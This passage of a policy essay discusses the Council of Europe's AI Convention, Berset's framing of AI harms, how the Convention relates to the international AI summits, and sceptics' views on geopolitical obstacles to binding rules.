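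Berset's examples of harm were fake images from Iran, Venezuela and Greenland, software that digitally undresses women and children, and students who let AI do their thinking. He did not mention the summits, although the New Delhi meeting was only a month away. He also did not discuss biological weapons or loss of control, but he quoted Stephen Hawking's remark that powerful AI could be the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity. He seems to see the Convention as the main defence, and frontier AI as one of many things it should be able to cover.

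A Council of Europe brochure quotes his article for TIME, which argues that the law must protect people from future forms of AI as well as today's. His argument supports reading the Convention broadly and perhaps adding a protocol. The brochure also counts "all G7 members" among the signatories, which is true only if France, Germany and Italy are counted through the EU. The phrase makes the Convention sound more widely accepted than it is.

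Some observers doubt that either the Convention or the summits can overcome political rivalry. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde (2025), of the French Institute of International Relations, sees international AI rules as reflecting geopolitical tensions and the competing ambitions of those involved. If that is right, better links between the Convention and the summits would achieve little, because the obstacle is governments' conflicting aims rather than a lack of forums.

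Hoxtell is less pessimistic about the Convention but does not expect it to become the world's main framework for AI. He thinks it will probably enter into force and exist alongside regional laws, voluntary principles and national legislation. He also warns that it could end up as a purely European treaty if major countries elsewhere do not ratify it.

The sceptics argue convincingly that better coordination between the Convention and the summits is unlikely to persuade the United States or China to accept binding limits. They are less convincing about smaller steps. South Korea asked to observe the Convention's committee even though the rivalry between the great powers had not changed, and the EU turned much of the Seoul text into duties that a regulator can check.
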